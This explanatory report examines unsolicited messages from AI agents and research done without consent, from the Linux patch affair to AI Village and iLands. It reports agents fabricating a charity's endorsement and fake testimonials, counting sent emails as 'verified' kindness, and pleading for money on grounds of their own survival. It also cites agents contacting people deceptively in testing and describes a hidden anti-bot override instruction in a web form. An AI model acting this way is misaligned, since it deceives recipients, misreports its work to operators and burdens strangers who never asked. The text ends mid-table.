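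Five times as many labelled calls may take less of people's time in total than the unlabelled calls they replace, though five times as many people have to answer the phone. If recipients hang up 20 seconds after hearing the label, 5,000 labelled calls take 28 hours of their time. If they would have stayed on the line for two minutes without it, 1,000 unlabelled calls take 33 hours.

When the law requires disclosure, a company that discloses is no longer at a disadvantage to other law-abiding companies, but it is still at a disadvantage to fraudsters, who also ignored the Do Not Call Registry. The findings on exposure give even an unscrupulous company some reason to disclose, but only if it expects to be found out and cares about its reputation.

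The usual reply is that the honest sender was not entitled to the 40 lost sales, because they depended on customers believing something the seller knew was false. On this view, the large drop in the 2019 experiment supports disclosure, because it shows how much the information mattered to people. The drop also comes close to meeting the FTC's test, since a fact that changes four out of five purchases is plainly material.

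Disclosure gives people accurate information, but they may use it badly. Some customers in that experiment presumably turned down an offer that suited them because they underrated a competent machine, and people in the cooperation game earned less than they could have. This could justify a longer explanation in some settings, such as telling customers that the assistant can see and change their account, but it hardly justifies letting the seller decide that customers are better off deceived.

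The case for disclosure is stronger when the contact is unsolicited. Someone who rings a company's helpline has already decided to spend time on the call, and can find out at any point what is answering. Someone who gets an unsolicited call or email has to decide within seconds whether it deserves attention, and many would treat an automated approach differently from a personal one. Late disclosure saved some of the sales in 2019, but it is not a compromise here, because it works for the seller by telling recipients after they have already given up their time.

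### Unwanted messages with an honest label

Rob Pike could see that an AI had written to him, and he was still furious. When an automated caller identifies itself to a salon, the salon at least gets a booking, but saying that a letter is from an AI does not make it welcome to a programmer who did not want it.

People also don't find a label in the message until they have opened the email or answered the call. An icon shown on the phone's screen before they answer, of the kind the FCC asked about, would tell them sooner, and a standard mark that software can read would let a mail program sort such messages before anyone sees them. Neither works if the agent leaves it out.

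It is also hard to write a label that tells people what they want to know. "Written with AI" applies whether an agent chose the recipient and wrote the letter alone or a person chose the recipient and used AI to correct the grammar. If senders put it on every email written or edited with a language model, it will soon appear on much ordinary correspondence, and readers will stop noticing it. Pike and the radio host wanted to know whether any person had decided to contact them. "No person chose to send you this message" would tell them, but few operators would volunteer to put that at the top of an email.

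## Research projects that contacted people without asking, 2020 to 2025

Universities generally expect researchers to get people's consent before including them in a study. Between 2020 and 2025, four research projects contacted people who had not agreed to take part, and all four drew complaints. Software did more of the work in each successive project. Researchers at the University of Minnesota wrote their own messages, a Princeton team used a program to choose the addresses, and a group in Zurich had a language model write the text. In AI Village, the agents chose the recipients and wrote the emails.

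### When researchers may do without consent

The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, draws on the Belmont Report of 1979. Under the report's principles, participants must receive information about a study, understand it and take part voluntarily. In *Informed consent is central to research ethics*, Trott explains that an ethics board must interpret such principles when deciding whether to approve a particular study.

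Some studies would not work if the participants knew about them. An experiment on whether landlords reply less often to people with foreign names, for example, cannot begin by telling the landlords its purpose. The Common Rule therefore lets a board waive consent on several conditions, of which these matter most here:

- The study poses no more than minimal risk, meaning harm or discomfort no greater than people ordinarily meet in daily life.
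- The researchers could not practicably carry out the study if they had to ask for consent. Extra cost or delay is not normally enough.
- The waiver does not harm the participants' rights or welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers explain the study to the participants afterwards (debriefing).

These conditions apply only to research on human subjects, and the Common Rule defines a human subject as a living individual *about whom* a researcher obtains information. Taking up someone's time is not enough to make them a human subject. If a researcher emails a library to ask about its opening hours, a person answers, but the answer is about the library. A board can conclude that such a study is not research on human subjects, and then the researcher needs neither consent nor a waiver.

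AI researchers have few guidelines of their own on these questions. *Human Participants in AI Research* (McKee, 2023) found that about 9% of papers at two leading AI conferences reported collecting new data from people. Fewer than a quarter of those papers confirmed that they had an independent ethics review.

### Deliberately flawed patches for Linux

Linux is a free operating system that runs much of the internet. Anyone can email a proposed change, called a patch, to the developers who maintain its core, the kernel, and they review it before accepting it. Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota wanted to know whether an attacker could get a security flaw through this review by hiding it in a patch that looked useful.

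University of Minnesota researchers sent their patches to Linux maintainers in August 2020. They used false identities, according to the timeline in Cook's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021), so the maintainers had no way of knowing they were part of a study. The university's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of them valid. destinyland's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* quotes a count of five from LWN, a news site for Linux developers, with real bugs in three. None got past review.

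The researchers consulted their ethics board only after a summary of their paper drew criticism that November. Wu and Lu (2020) argue in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that they were studying problems in the review process, not the behaviour of individuals, and that they collected no personal information. The board decided that the project was not research on humans.

One of the four researchers who first complained about the paper rejected this reasoning in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). He counted wasted time as a harm and argued that a research group cannot judge the ethics of its own experiment. Another reader thought it absurd to treat a bad patch like a medical experiment, and pointed out that his employer regularly sent its staff fake phishing emails. Somebody replied that a senior manager would have authorised those emails and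 that the staff had probably agreed to such tests in their terms of employment. By the same standard, Wu and Lu could have asked a leader of the Linux project to approve the test without warning the reviewers.

In April 2021 another developer at Minnesota submitted poor patches from an experimental bug-finding tool. Kernel developers suspected the deception was continuing, and the project banned the whole university from contributing. The researchers withdrew their paper, and *An open letter to the Linux community* (Lu, Wu and Pakki, 2021) apologised for the extra work.

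According to Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal*, 85 developers helped re-review 435 earlier contributions from the University of Minnesota. This took far more effort than reading the original deceptive patches. Most of the extra work was needed because the maintainers, having found one deception, could no longer assume that the university's other work was honest.

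### Privacy questions to website owners

Data protection laws in California and the European Union entitle people to see, on request, the data a company holds about them. In 2021 researchers at Princeton and at Radboud University in the Netherlands studied how websites handled such requests. Their program took sites from lists of popular websites and online trackers, looked for a suitable email address on each, and estimated how likely that address was to be the right one.

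According to Princeton University's description of the study, the program sent nothing if it was unsure of the address. If it was fairly confident, it sent questions that openly described the study. If it was more confident still, it sent one or more emails that posed as enquiries from ordinary users. The description does not give the number of websites contacted.

The disguised emails in Princeton's privacy study mentioned neither Princeton nor any research, and asked for an answer within 45 days, according to MediaPost's *Princeton To Delete Data From Botched 'Secret Shopper' Privacy Study*. Some recipients feared an investigation or a lawsuit. Jeff Kosseff, a professor of cybersecurity law who had practised privacy law for more than a decade, would still have needed to do research before answering. Boing Boing's *Princeton study tricked small websites into thinking they could be sued*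 (2021) quotes his warning that many small businesses would have to pay an outside lawyer.

Princeton's ethics board had decided that the study was not research on human subjects, since it concerned websites' policies and the emails did not ask for personal information. The researchers compared their method to that of a secret shopper, who poses as a customer to test a business. The comparison is reasonable for a large company that pays staff to answer privacy questions. But *FLOSS developers and open web activists are people too* objects that many sites belong to individuals, and that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to take part. When one person runs a site in their spare time, that person has to deal with any question sent to it.

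Jonathan Mayer, who led the study, stopped the emails on 15 December 2021 and apologised. The team then wrote to the recipients again to identify the study and tell them to disregard the first message. It deleted all the responses by the end of the year. The second message served as a debriefing, but it came only after people had complained, and some may already have paid for advice.

### Undisclosed AI comments on Reddit

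People on the Reddit forum r/changemyview post opinions and invite others to argue against them. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had a language model write replies there to test whether it could change people's minds. They posted about 1,700 comments from 34 accounts, according to Ho (2025). Twenty-one of the accounts were eventually shadow-banned, so other users could not see their posts.

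The researchers did not tell the forum's users about the experiment. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that some of the experiment's accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The users had asked for replies, so the contact was not unsolicited in the way an email from a stranger is. But the forum banned AI-generated comments, so users had reason to think the replies would come from people.

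An ethics committee at the university had reviewed the project and made recommendations, which the researchers did not follow, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The committee's assessments were not binding. According to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, the researchers switched methods after the review without seeking new approval, moving from arguments based on values to replies tailored to guesses about each user's age, race, gender, politics and location.

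The researchers had checked every comment for harmful content before posting it. Willison gave them some credit for this in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, but still objected that the comments were unrequested and did not disclose that AI wrote them. Human review of each message is evidently not enough if the recipient is deceived about who wrote it.

The researchers eventually told the forum's moderators what they had done. In a message quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the rule against AI comments but called the study "crucial" because of the topic's importance to society. This is a fairly weak argument from impracticability, because Gallegos and colleagues studied AI persuasion with an ordinary survey experiment. People who sign up for a survey may react differently from people in a real debate, but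 that difference hardly justifies posting as an invented rape survivor.

The moderators announced the experiment to their users on 26 April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and Reddit began making legal demands. 404 Media's *Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment* reported that the researchers had decided not to publish their results and that the committee planned to consult online communities before future experiments.

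### AI Village's emails to charities and journalists

Sage has run AI Village since April 2025 to see what agents do with a broad goal and little supervision. Staff post a goal in the agents' group chat and then rarely intervene. The agents usually work on each goal for a week or more. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models had worked on 16 goals by the end of that year. The models had raised about $2,000 for charity, sold merchandise and organised a small event in a San Francisco park.

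In September the agents' goal was to design and run an experiment on people. One agent emailed more than 25 professors at American universities to recruit participants, with almost no success. The agents' plans promised participants money, confidentiality and approval by an ethics board, none of which the agents could provide. AI Village's *Research Robots* says that staff stepped in because they worried about misleading participants. So Sage was already thinking about what its agents told strangers, but not yet about whether the agents should write to them.

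From 20 October the agents worked on reducing global poverty. They built an online tool to check whether someone qualifies for benefits, and the agents running on Anthropic's Claude models emailed charities to promote it. In November they promoted a puzzle game to games journalists and podcast hosts. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that these agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

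Most of the emails contained false statements. The charity Heifer International replied twice, declining the tool both times. One agent told the others that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents' emails to other charities then claimed that Heifer found the tool valuable, later that it had adopted the tool, and then that it was using it around the world. One agent had recorded both the refusal and the supposed validation in its notes, and kept repeating the claim. The emails about the game included made-up player numbers and testimonials from teachers who did not exist. The agents on other companies' models wrote far fewer emails, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sent seven that were accurate.

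These emails could do more damage than a thank-you letter. A charity might have adopted a poor tool because it trusted Heifer's judgement, and Heifer could not have known that someone was using its name.

Tekofsky's article of 21 November examined at length whether the agents had lied. Sage did not tell the agents to stop writing to strangers until five weeks later. Willison quotes Adam Binksmith, who helped create the project, as saying that he and his colleagues probably should have given that instruction during the poverty goal.

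### Random acts of kindness

On 22 December Binksmith asked ten agents to spend Christmas week doing as many acts of kindness as they could for a variety of people. An act would count only if the agents got confirmation that it was appreciated. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), on Sage's own website, reproduces his message. The goal rewarded volume and gave the agents a reason to seek a response from every recipient.

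Within minutes several agents had decided to send thank-you emails. On the first day one sent 11 and another 24. Over the week they wrote to craft bloggers, teachers and programmers, to Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, and to the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Fei-Fei Li. By the end of Christmas Eve they had counted 118 "verified" acts. An act was supposed to count only if the recipient appreciated it. The agents could not control that, and instead counted an act once they had checked that Gmail had sent the message. They had only one confirmed warm reply, from a Canadian business that repairs cane chairs.

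At 10:14 a.m. Pacific time on Christmas Day, the agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 wrote to Anders Hejlsberg, who designed several programming languages. It wrote to Guido van Rossum, the creator of Python, at 10:28 and to Rob Pike at 10:43. In the email to Pike, the agent praised the Go language, the Plan 9 operating system, his text editors, his books and his part in inventing UTF-8, the standard way of encoding text on the web. It also thanked him for showing that the best solutions remove complexity.

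Pike replied publicly on the social network Bluesky. He was angry about the money and natural resources that the AI industry consumes, and about its "vile machines" thanking him for simpler software. He did not mention the time it took to read the email. He objected to being thanked by a machine, so a shorter or better-written email would not have helped.

Others replied to the agent. Van Rossum wrote only "Stop." The programmer Dan Abramov asked it to tell the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had done so.

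Whether the emails were spam depends on the definition. *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, from emailexpert, contrasts Spamhaus, which counts all unsolicited bulk email as spam, with the industry group M3AAWG, which focuses on senders who disguise bulk mail as personal letters. These emails came from genuine accounts and carried a notice that an AI system had written them.

The complaints may not have changed the agents' behaviour. AI Digest's summary of the week, which an AI model wrote, dates both replies to 18:10 UTC on Christmas Day, but the logs that Willison extracted show that the agent did not write to van Rossum until 18:28. When the agent reacted to the complaints, it also said that they supported "Adam's new policy", which Binksmith announced on 26 December. The agents therefore seem to have stopped because their operator told them to, and to have read the complaints as confirmation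 that he was right.

Binksmith's new policy banned emails to anyone who had not contacted the agents first. Some agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, which would have taken up other strangers' time, and 37 minutes later he also banned proposing code or commenting on GitHub. The agents then wrote a guide to "consent-centric" kindness. When a member of the project's community suggested a website where people could ask for help, the agents built a working form within hours, with a consent box and a limit on the number of requests. They asked Binksmith to approve it, but he had not answered when the goal ended that day.

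### Sage's case and Willison's

Sage justifies the project by arguing that standard tests measure narrow skills under controlled conditions, and so miss what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and a vague goal. Tekofsky describes the results as existence proofs, which show that a behaviour can occur but not how often it does. In *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’*, Hawking quotes Binksmith's view that observing how agents pursue open-ended goals is "generally valuable and important". Binksmith added that agents need email accounts for real tasks such as running a shop, and that the Christmas emails had probably wasted very little time.

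Willison agreed that AI Village was an interesting test of the models, but he objected to it taking up the time of people who had nothing to do with it. For the same reason, he thought the November article missed the point by dwelling on the agents' errors. Even an accurate email to a charity would have gone out without a person deciding it was worth sending.

Sage could have learned most of what it reported without delivering the emails, because the false claims about Heifer were in the text, including the text of emails to addresses that did not exist. Jha and colleagues used a simulated email tool. Agents may behave differently in a simulation if they suspect a test, and Tekofsky reports that the newer agents more often assume they are being tested. But Sage's staff could have let the agents write to real addresses and held the emails for review.

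Delivering the emails showed that people disliked them more than Sage had predicted. But this is a finding about the recipients, and research on how people react normally requires their consent.

Sage has since moved most of the way to Willison's position. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that an agent must now submit the recipient and the text to staff before it contacts anyone new. Staff approve the request only if the message should provide "substantial value" to the recipient, because agents had often overestimated this value or ignored it. Replies to people who wrote first need no approval. This rule goes further than Willison's by requiring the person who decides to consider the recipient's interest as well as the sender's. It still relies on the agents following an instruction, because they keep their own email accounts.

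### Whether AI Village could have had a waiver

Sage's published accounts of AI Village do not mention an ethics review of the project itself. The Common Rule probably did not require one, since it mainly covers research that the US government conducts or funds. It also did not cover most of the companies and individuals whose agents wrote to strangers in 2026.

A board might have reasoned as Princeton's did and found that Sage was studying software, not the people it wrote to. That is plausible for the emails to charities but harder to defend for the Christmas emails, because an act counted only if the recipient confirmed appreciating it, so the result was information about a person. Sage also published some of the replies with the senders' names.

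If the board treated the recipients as human subjects, most of the thank-you letters would probably have met the minimal-risk condition. People get unwanted email every day, and most forget it quickly. Publishing replies by default adds a privacy risk that ordinary junk mail does not have, but the notice in the email at least warned people before they answered. The emails that misused Heifer's name are less likely to have met that condition.

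The project would have failed the impracticability requirement because Sage could have invited volunteers through its website, where the project already had an audience. Sage could not, however, have emailed Pike to ask permission without sending the kind of message he objected to. Sage has continued the research under the approval rule, which is the best evidence that the research did not depend on surprising strangers.

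The record on debriefing is mixed. AI Village's emails named the project and disclosed that an AI system was writing, whereas the Minnesota patches, the Zurich comments and Princeton's disguised enquiries concealed their origin. But AI Village's emails did not explain that the agent had chosen the recipient while pursuing a goal that rewarded quantity. Binksmith explained this later on Twitter, in reply to Willison. Princeton wrote to its recipients individually, but a second unrequested email is also a burden, and Mayer sought the agreement of people who run email systems before sending it.

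The form that the agents built on 26 December would have made a waiver unnecessary, since everyone they helped would have asked for it.

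## AI agents writing to strangers in 2026

The AI Village emails of 2025 came from one project with about ten agents. In 2026 a student, several start-ups and some unnamed operators ran agents that wrote to philosophers, journalists and software developers, often because the agents were short of money. By September one platform had more than 27,000 agents, and some people received a dozen or more letters from them within days.

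### The email to Henry Shevlin

In late February 2026 Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge who studies whether AI can be conscious, received an email headed "A note from an unusual reader" about one of his recent papers. In the opening lines, which Futurism published, the sender introduced itself as Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model running as an agent with memory that lasted between sessions. It wrote that Shevlin's work dealt with questions it actually faced.

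Alexander Yue, a student at Stanford University, wrote the agent in 306 lines of code. According to Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you*, Yue gave it a memory, access to the web and a fixed amount of credit, and let it choose its own activities and identity. The agent read philosophy papers and then emailed Shevlin, as well as a researcher at Anthropic and another at Google DeepMind. The instructions Fast Company describes do not mention writing to anyone.

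Yue thinks the limited number of sessions led the agent to look for something meaningful to do with each one. Shevlin thinks models tend to talk about consciousness because people do, and the models learned from people's writing. Neither takes the email as evidence that the agent was conscious.

Shevlin replied but got no answer. Yue suspects that an error kept the agent from reading the reply, while Faisal (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Emailed a Philosopher to Ask If It Was Conscious* that the agent had used up its budget. Either way, the agent would not have read a request to stop. For most of a month, Shevlin would also have had nobody else to complain to, because Yue had not come forward.

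That month, some people doubted that an AI had written the email. flyingpenguin's *Cambridge Philosopher Says Anthropic Sent Russell’s Teapot to His Inbox* objected that the only evidence for an AI sender was the email's own text. The objection was fair at the time, since a person could have typed the same words. Yue's account answered it in Shevlin's case, but most people who get such a letter never hear from the operator.

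Shevlin posted about the email on social media, and other agents that came across the post soon wrote to him with questions. He expects thoughtful, highly personal emails from agents to become normal, and thinks he may need an agent of his own to filter them.

### An appeal for money to Toby Ord

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, received a letter from an agent asking him to pay for its continued existence. The agent said it chose him because he had "thought carefully about AI welfare economics", according to Tom's Guide's *This isn’t a Turing test scenario*. The same article describes an email to Cameron Berg, who had published a paper on language models' reports of subjective experience. The sender, an agent using the name Isabella Cognita, offered to help with his research by describing its own case.

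The appeal to Ord probably came from iLands, a platform where people create agents that earn money. iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* presents one of its agents, Zack Addy, as a forensic anthropologist who wrote to Ord. It says that Ord shared the letter and that Zack became the first agent in its records with verified dollar earnings, though the money did not necessarily come from Ord.

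An appeal like this puts a different kind of pressure on the reader than a sales email does, because Ord's correspondent suggested that a refusal might end its existence, while refusing a sales email only means going without a service. The agent may have been right that it would stop running, but that does not establish that stopping would be bad for it. Kgomo points out that a claim of distress in an email cannot establish this either, because the wording may reflect the operator, the instructions or the platform.

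On 2 September another agent, "Sam Ellis", which introduced itself as an AI journalist, wrote to Ord to ask about agents that contact researchers for help or funding. It told him that a human operator reviewed its publication decisions. Kgomo observes that a person who approves what an agent publishes may not have approved whom it writes to.

### The two letters to Bruce Schneier

The emails that Schneier published on 2 September did not ask for money, although the first agent, which signed itself Tenner, had a day to bring its wallet to $10. Tenner reported that in twenty hours no website had stopped it by asking for proof of identity, because other barriers always came first. These included captchas (puzzles meant to keep software out), blocks on internet addresses that belong to data centres, rules against new accounts, and payment services that take days to release money.

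Tenner also complained that websites treat honest and dishonest bots alike. It wrote that it said it was an AI in the first line of everything it posted, and that sites refused it just as they would a program that didn't disclose this. In its view, every incentive therefore favoured concealment.

Tenner had little direct evidence for comparing declared with undeclared attempts, because by its own account it always declared itself. But the conclusion follows from how most of the barriers work. A captcha or an address block operates before the site receives any text, so a label in the text cannot make a difference. A site owner who wants no automated accounts is unaffected, but one who would admit a few labelled agents cannot use the label to let them in, and an operator gains nothing from following a disclosure rule.

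Email was much easier. Tenner reported that it had set up a working address without a domain name, a payment card or a phone number. It said that receiving servers, including Google's, accepted six of the seven messages it sent, and that a small hosting company refused the seventh. All these figures come from the agent itself. The second agent that wrote to Schneier, however, reported that most mail providers refused messages from its server, and it sent its letter through another service.

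That second letter described a survey of Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. The agent counted 257 sites that required an application to join, and found that eight had hidden or placed an instruction for language models in the form. The form on the largest has an instruction for any bot to ignore everything else and answer with the sum of 24 and 24. People ignore this, so an answer of "48" exposes a careless model. The agent added that the trick would work only as long as models naively followed the instruction.

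Schneier found both letters "vaguely coherent" and was not surprised to get them. He supposed that AI models learn from their training text that he is someone to write to about random security problems, and remarked that many humans behave the same way.

### How agents on iLands pay for their own computing

A user who creates an agent on iLands gives it a character, and the platform gives it between 3,000 and 10,000 tokens. A token here is a unit of money, not a fragment of text. The founder, Kaixin Tang, valued 1,000 tokens at roughly one dollar's worth of computing. The agent spends tokens whenever it thinks, replies or makes something, and it can earn more by selling its work. Things That Caught My Attention's *Dan, stop encouraging it* (2026) compares the controlling software to a supervisor that decides how long each agent gets to run.

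In a post that recipients were sharing by 10 September, Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, each spending about 230 tokens a day on average. At that rate, the starting balance lasts between 13 and 43 days. If an agent keeps the whole fee, a single $20 sale would buy another 20,000 tokens, which is more than its starting balance and would last 87 days.

An agent whose balance reaches zero goes into what iLands calls "Deep Rest", from which it can recover. The letters that presented a sale as a matter of survival therefore made the danger sound more final than it was. Only 173 agents, well under 1% of the total, were in Deep Rest when Tang wrote, but the company was paying much of the computing cost itself, and many agents may have been too new to run out of money.

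### What the iLands letters offered

Koebler and a colleague at 404 Media listed some services that agents had offered them within a few days. One agent offered to fact-check an article for $20. Another had found small mistakes in obscure maps, and a third offered to watch footage from unsecured surveillance cameras and describe what happened. Several asked to be interviewed or paid to explain what it is like to be an agent that nobody hires.

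Some of the letters showed real research. An agent named Leo Ashford told Ernie Smith, who writes the newsletter Tedium, that the error page on his website repeated a myth about the origin of the "404" message. The agent then offered to do such research for him. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), Smith describes getting over a dozen of these pitches in three days, typically for around $25. He was particularly insulted because the agents were trying to sell him the kind of work he does for a living as a freelancer.

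Other letters appealed to pity. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, which had received no orders in 26 days and described looking for work as a "survival mechanic". Its profile picture appeared to show a child. Dan Hon, who writes *Things That Caught My Attention*, got a letter from an agent that announced its failures in the subject line. The agent was 18 days old, had sold nothing, and was offering written descriptions of walks it had taken on Google Street View.

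Journalists and academics received many of the letters. IFLScience's *iLands* (2026) notes that the magazine accepts pitches from freelancers, "just not from chatbots". Jeff Sebo, who researches AI consciousness and welfare at New York University, gave the highest published count. He first noticed the emails on 9 September and estimated that he had received about 40 within a week, some less than half an hour apart. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. A few agents only asked him questions, but most asked for a donation or offered to work for pay.

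### The founder's apology

Tang apologised to Sebo publicly and said that iLands had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails", meaning that neither the company nor the agents' users had told the agents to write to Sebo. *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, by favour_ilands, quotes Tang as saying that "agent autonomy is no excuse for burdening someone else's inbox".

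The company quite plausibly never told its agents to write to strangers, but that matters less than it seems. It had given them a balance that ran down, a way to send email and a reward for finding customers, so they didn't need to be told, just as Sage's agents didn't need to be told to thank famous programmers. Tang had argued that iLands did not invent scarcity, because computing costs money. But most operators pay for their agents' computing. iLands tied each agent's running time to its earnings while covering much of the bill anyway, so the pressure to sell came more from the platform's design than from the cost of computing.

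iLands added a way to refuse its emails soon after the first ones went out. favour_ilands dates the change to 14 September, when Smith updated his article to mention a new unsubscribe link. Koebler confirmed the next day that the link also let people refuse all email from iLands at once. This option is essential because iLands has 27,000 agents, and nobody can refuse them one at a time.

People can use an unsubscribe link only after they receive the first letter. Hon's arrived on 16 September, two days after the update. Tang said iLands was also reviewing limits on how much agents could send, controls for people who wanted no further contact, and "cross-agent deduplication", which would presumably stop several agents from sending the same person nearly the same letter.

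### Why many agents chose the same people

The 40 letters could have reached Sebo without anyone directing the agents to him. An agent looking for someone who might care about an AI running out of money will soon find the few academics who write about AI welfare. Language models learn from much of the same text, and their web searches return many of the same pages, so agents with the same problem tend to find the same names. Schneier's guess about his own letters fits this explanation. Publicity then brings more letters, as it did for Shevlin, because a post about one agent's letter shows other agents where to write.

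Suppose there are *N* agents, and each has a probability *p* of writing to a particular person in a given week. That person can expect *N* × *p* letters. If Sebo's 40 letters came from 40 different agents, then

*p* ≈ 40 ÷ 27,000 ≈ 0.0015

or about one agent in 675. Each of those agents could have obeyed a strict rule never to write to the same stranger twice, and Sebo would still have received all 40.

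A cap on how many emails each agent may send helps somewhat more, because it lowers *p* for everyone. But even if every agent could send only one email a week, 27,000 emails could go out each week, and the same few hundred people might receive most of them. The cap also has to tighten as the platform grows, because if the number of agents triples and nothing else changes, Sebo will get three times as many emails.

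A limit on the emails that all agents together may send to one person protects the recipient. iLands is well placed to impose one because the emails came from its own domain and it can count them, but a platform cannot count the emails that other companies' agents send. In August, Jay, the founder of the database management program DB Pro, mentioned his product in a discussion on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He recounts in *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me* that two agents wrote to him on the same day as a result. One was from iLands and the other from a company called Organ, so a limit at iLands would have counted only one of the emails.

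The DB Pro case is also the better evidence that agents converge without coordinating, because two unrelated companies' agents are unlikely to have shared information. The thread had more than a thousand comments, but both agents may have written to many of the other commenters, which would make the overlap less surprising. The agents on iLands may not have been fully independent. The platform lets them socialise, and its job-seeking agents have formed a group called The Guild, so some could have passed names to one another.

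### Recipients who minded less

Jay did not think the two emails he received were scandalous. The iLands agent offered a study of his competitors for $20 and promised not to write again. The Organ agent asked whether his 40% discount was making up for a lack of marketing, which he found slightly unfair but hard to ignore. Both agents disclosed that they were machines, which he preferred to an automated email disguised as a personal one.

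He objected to what would happen if many operators did the same, now that sending a personal email takes so little effort. He also expected people to share less on forums if every useful detail brought a sales letter. Under his proposed rules, an agent would disclose what it is, name the public source that led it to the recipient, make a specific offer without flattery, and stop after one message unless it gets a reply. It would also write only to people whom its owner would have contacted personally. This last rule would limit volume in much the same way as the delegation principle that Pattison and colleagues propose.

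Jay also suggested that an agent that finds him on Hacker News should talk to him there. That may not be possible if Tenner's report is accurate, since the site let an agent register and then hid its posts from other users. The easiest way for an agent to reach someone it found in a public discussion may therefore be to write to their private inbox, which is more intrusive than replying in public.

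The letter Kgomo received criticised how he was presenting his publishing software and offered him a memo about it. It ended by saying that "no is a complete answer". He thought the criticism was relevant, which made him worry about getting more letters like it. People can reject an irrelevant pitch in a moment, but they are inclined to read a plausible criticism of their own work carefully, and nobody can do that for every sender.

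Danjou was more welcoming in *An AI Agent Emailed Me*. An agent named Elif, which had no customers and a small budget from a researcher in Arizona, sent him information he found useful. He considered its honesty refreshing and told it to write again in a few weeks.

| Recipient | Letters reported | Period | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danjou | 1 | One occasion | Found it useful and invited another |
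| Kgomo | 1 | One occasion | Found it relevant but did not know who was responsible |
| Jay | 2 | One day | Accepted these two, worried about the numbers to come |
| Tangermann | More than 12 | Six weeks | Called it begging |
| Smith, in Tedium | More than 12 | Three days | Angry and insulted |
| Sebo | About 40 | One week | Published excerpts |

People who received one or two letters were noticeably calmer than those who received a dozen. Six people are too few to prove that the number of letters was the reason, and Smith and Tangermann also had other objections. But Danjou would probably have enjoyed a fortieth letter less than his first.

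### What the published cases leave out

People who publish accounts of emails from agents are unusual among recipients. Journalists and academics who write about AI are more likely than others to be on an agent's list, and much more likely to tell the public about it. A shop owner who deletes such an email leaves no record, and neither does a customer who pays $20 and is happy with the result. The published cases therefore show what agents can do and how some people react, but not how most people react.

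Nobody has published a count of all the emails these agents send. Kgomo notes that a count would require delivery records over a defined period, which the platforms and mailbox providers hold. If there were 27,000 agents, the weekly total would be 27,000 if each sent one email a week and about 1.9 million if each sent ten a day.

Even the individual counts are rough. The agent favour_ilands, which has an interest in the matter because it is on iLands, pointed out that Smith's article gives three different figures: half a dozen emails in two days, over a dozen in three days, and a set that arrived within three hours. These figures may be consistent, since the last refers to the four emails that Smith reproduced, and more may have arrived while he was writing. But a reader could easily quote whichever figure suits their argument.

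The published letters may also make agents look more honest than they are. In nearly all of them, the sender disclosed that it was a machine. Without that disclosure, most recipients would have taken the letter for an ordinary pitch and never written about it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes agents that contacted real people deceptively during testing without being instructed to deceive anyone.

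### iLands after September

On 23 October iLands reported 77,508 active agents, almost three times Tang's earlier figure, though the two counts may be based on slightly different definitions of an agent. If the number of letters had grown in proportion, Sebo would have been getting about 115 a week. The complaints described above date from August and September, so they cannot show whether this happened or whether the company's new controls prevented it.

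By the same date, 5,210 of the agents had also posted, replied or updated a profile on the social network X. An unsubscribe link in an email does not stop an agent from replying to the recipient on X.

Meanwhile, iLands was presenting some of the unsolicited letters as success stories. Its 20 featured agents in October included Zack Addy, which wrote to Ord, and Pip, which had written to Shevlin looking for work and received a paid commission. Shevlin was evidently content with that exchange, and the company was entitled to mention it. But a user who reads about Pip learns that writing to a well-known stranger can lead to paid work, not how many similar letters went unanswered. The sums iLands mentions for its featured agents are small, between $20 and $105, but at the September rate of spending, $105 would keep an average agent running for more than a year.

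Other agents on the platform looked for customers without writing to anyone. iLands says Rob, a songwriter, chose "an open door over cold outreach". Rob has a public page, offers a free first verse, and takes payment only after agreeing on the work. favour_ilands published its article on a site for programmers on 12 October and ended it by inviting readers to send in a claim for checking. It contrasted this approach with Leo Ashford's letters, writing that the agents involved had emailed strangers who never asked, while it wrote "where people came looking".

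## What the law in force at the end of 2026 requires of an agent's message

In late 2026, the rules for an AI agent's message to a stranger depend on what the message is for, how it is sent and which country's law applies. Four examples show the differences. One agent emails a stranger an offer to do research for $20, as agents on iLands did. Another emails a programmer to thank them for their work, a third emails a scientist to ask for a dataset, and a fourth calls someone's mobile phone and speaks in a synthetic voice.

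The table assumes that a business runs the agent in the same jurisdiction as the recipient, and that the recipient is a private individual who has not agreed to any contact. An "AI notice" tells the recipient that the sender is a machine. A "privacy notice" explains who is using the recipient's personal data and why.

| Message | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
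| Emailed offer of paid work | No consent; advertising label, postal address and opt-out | Consent first; AI notice and privacy notice | Consent first; privacy notice |
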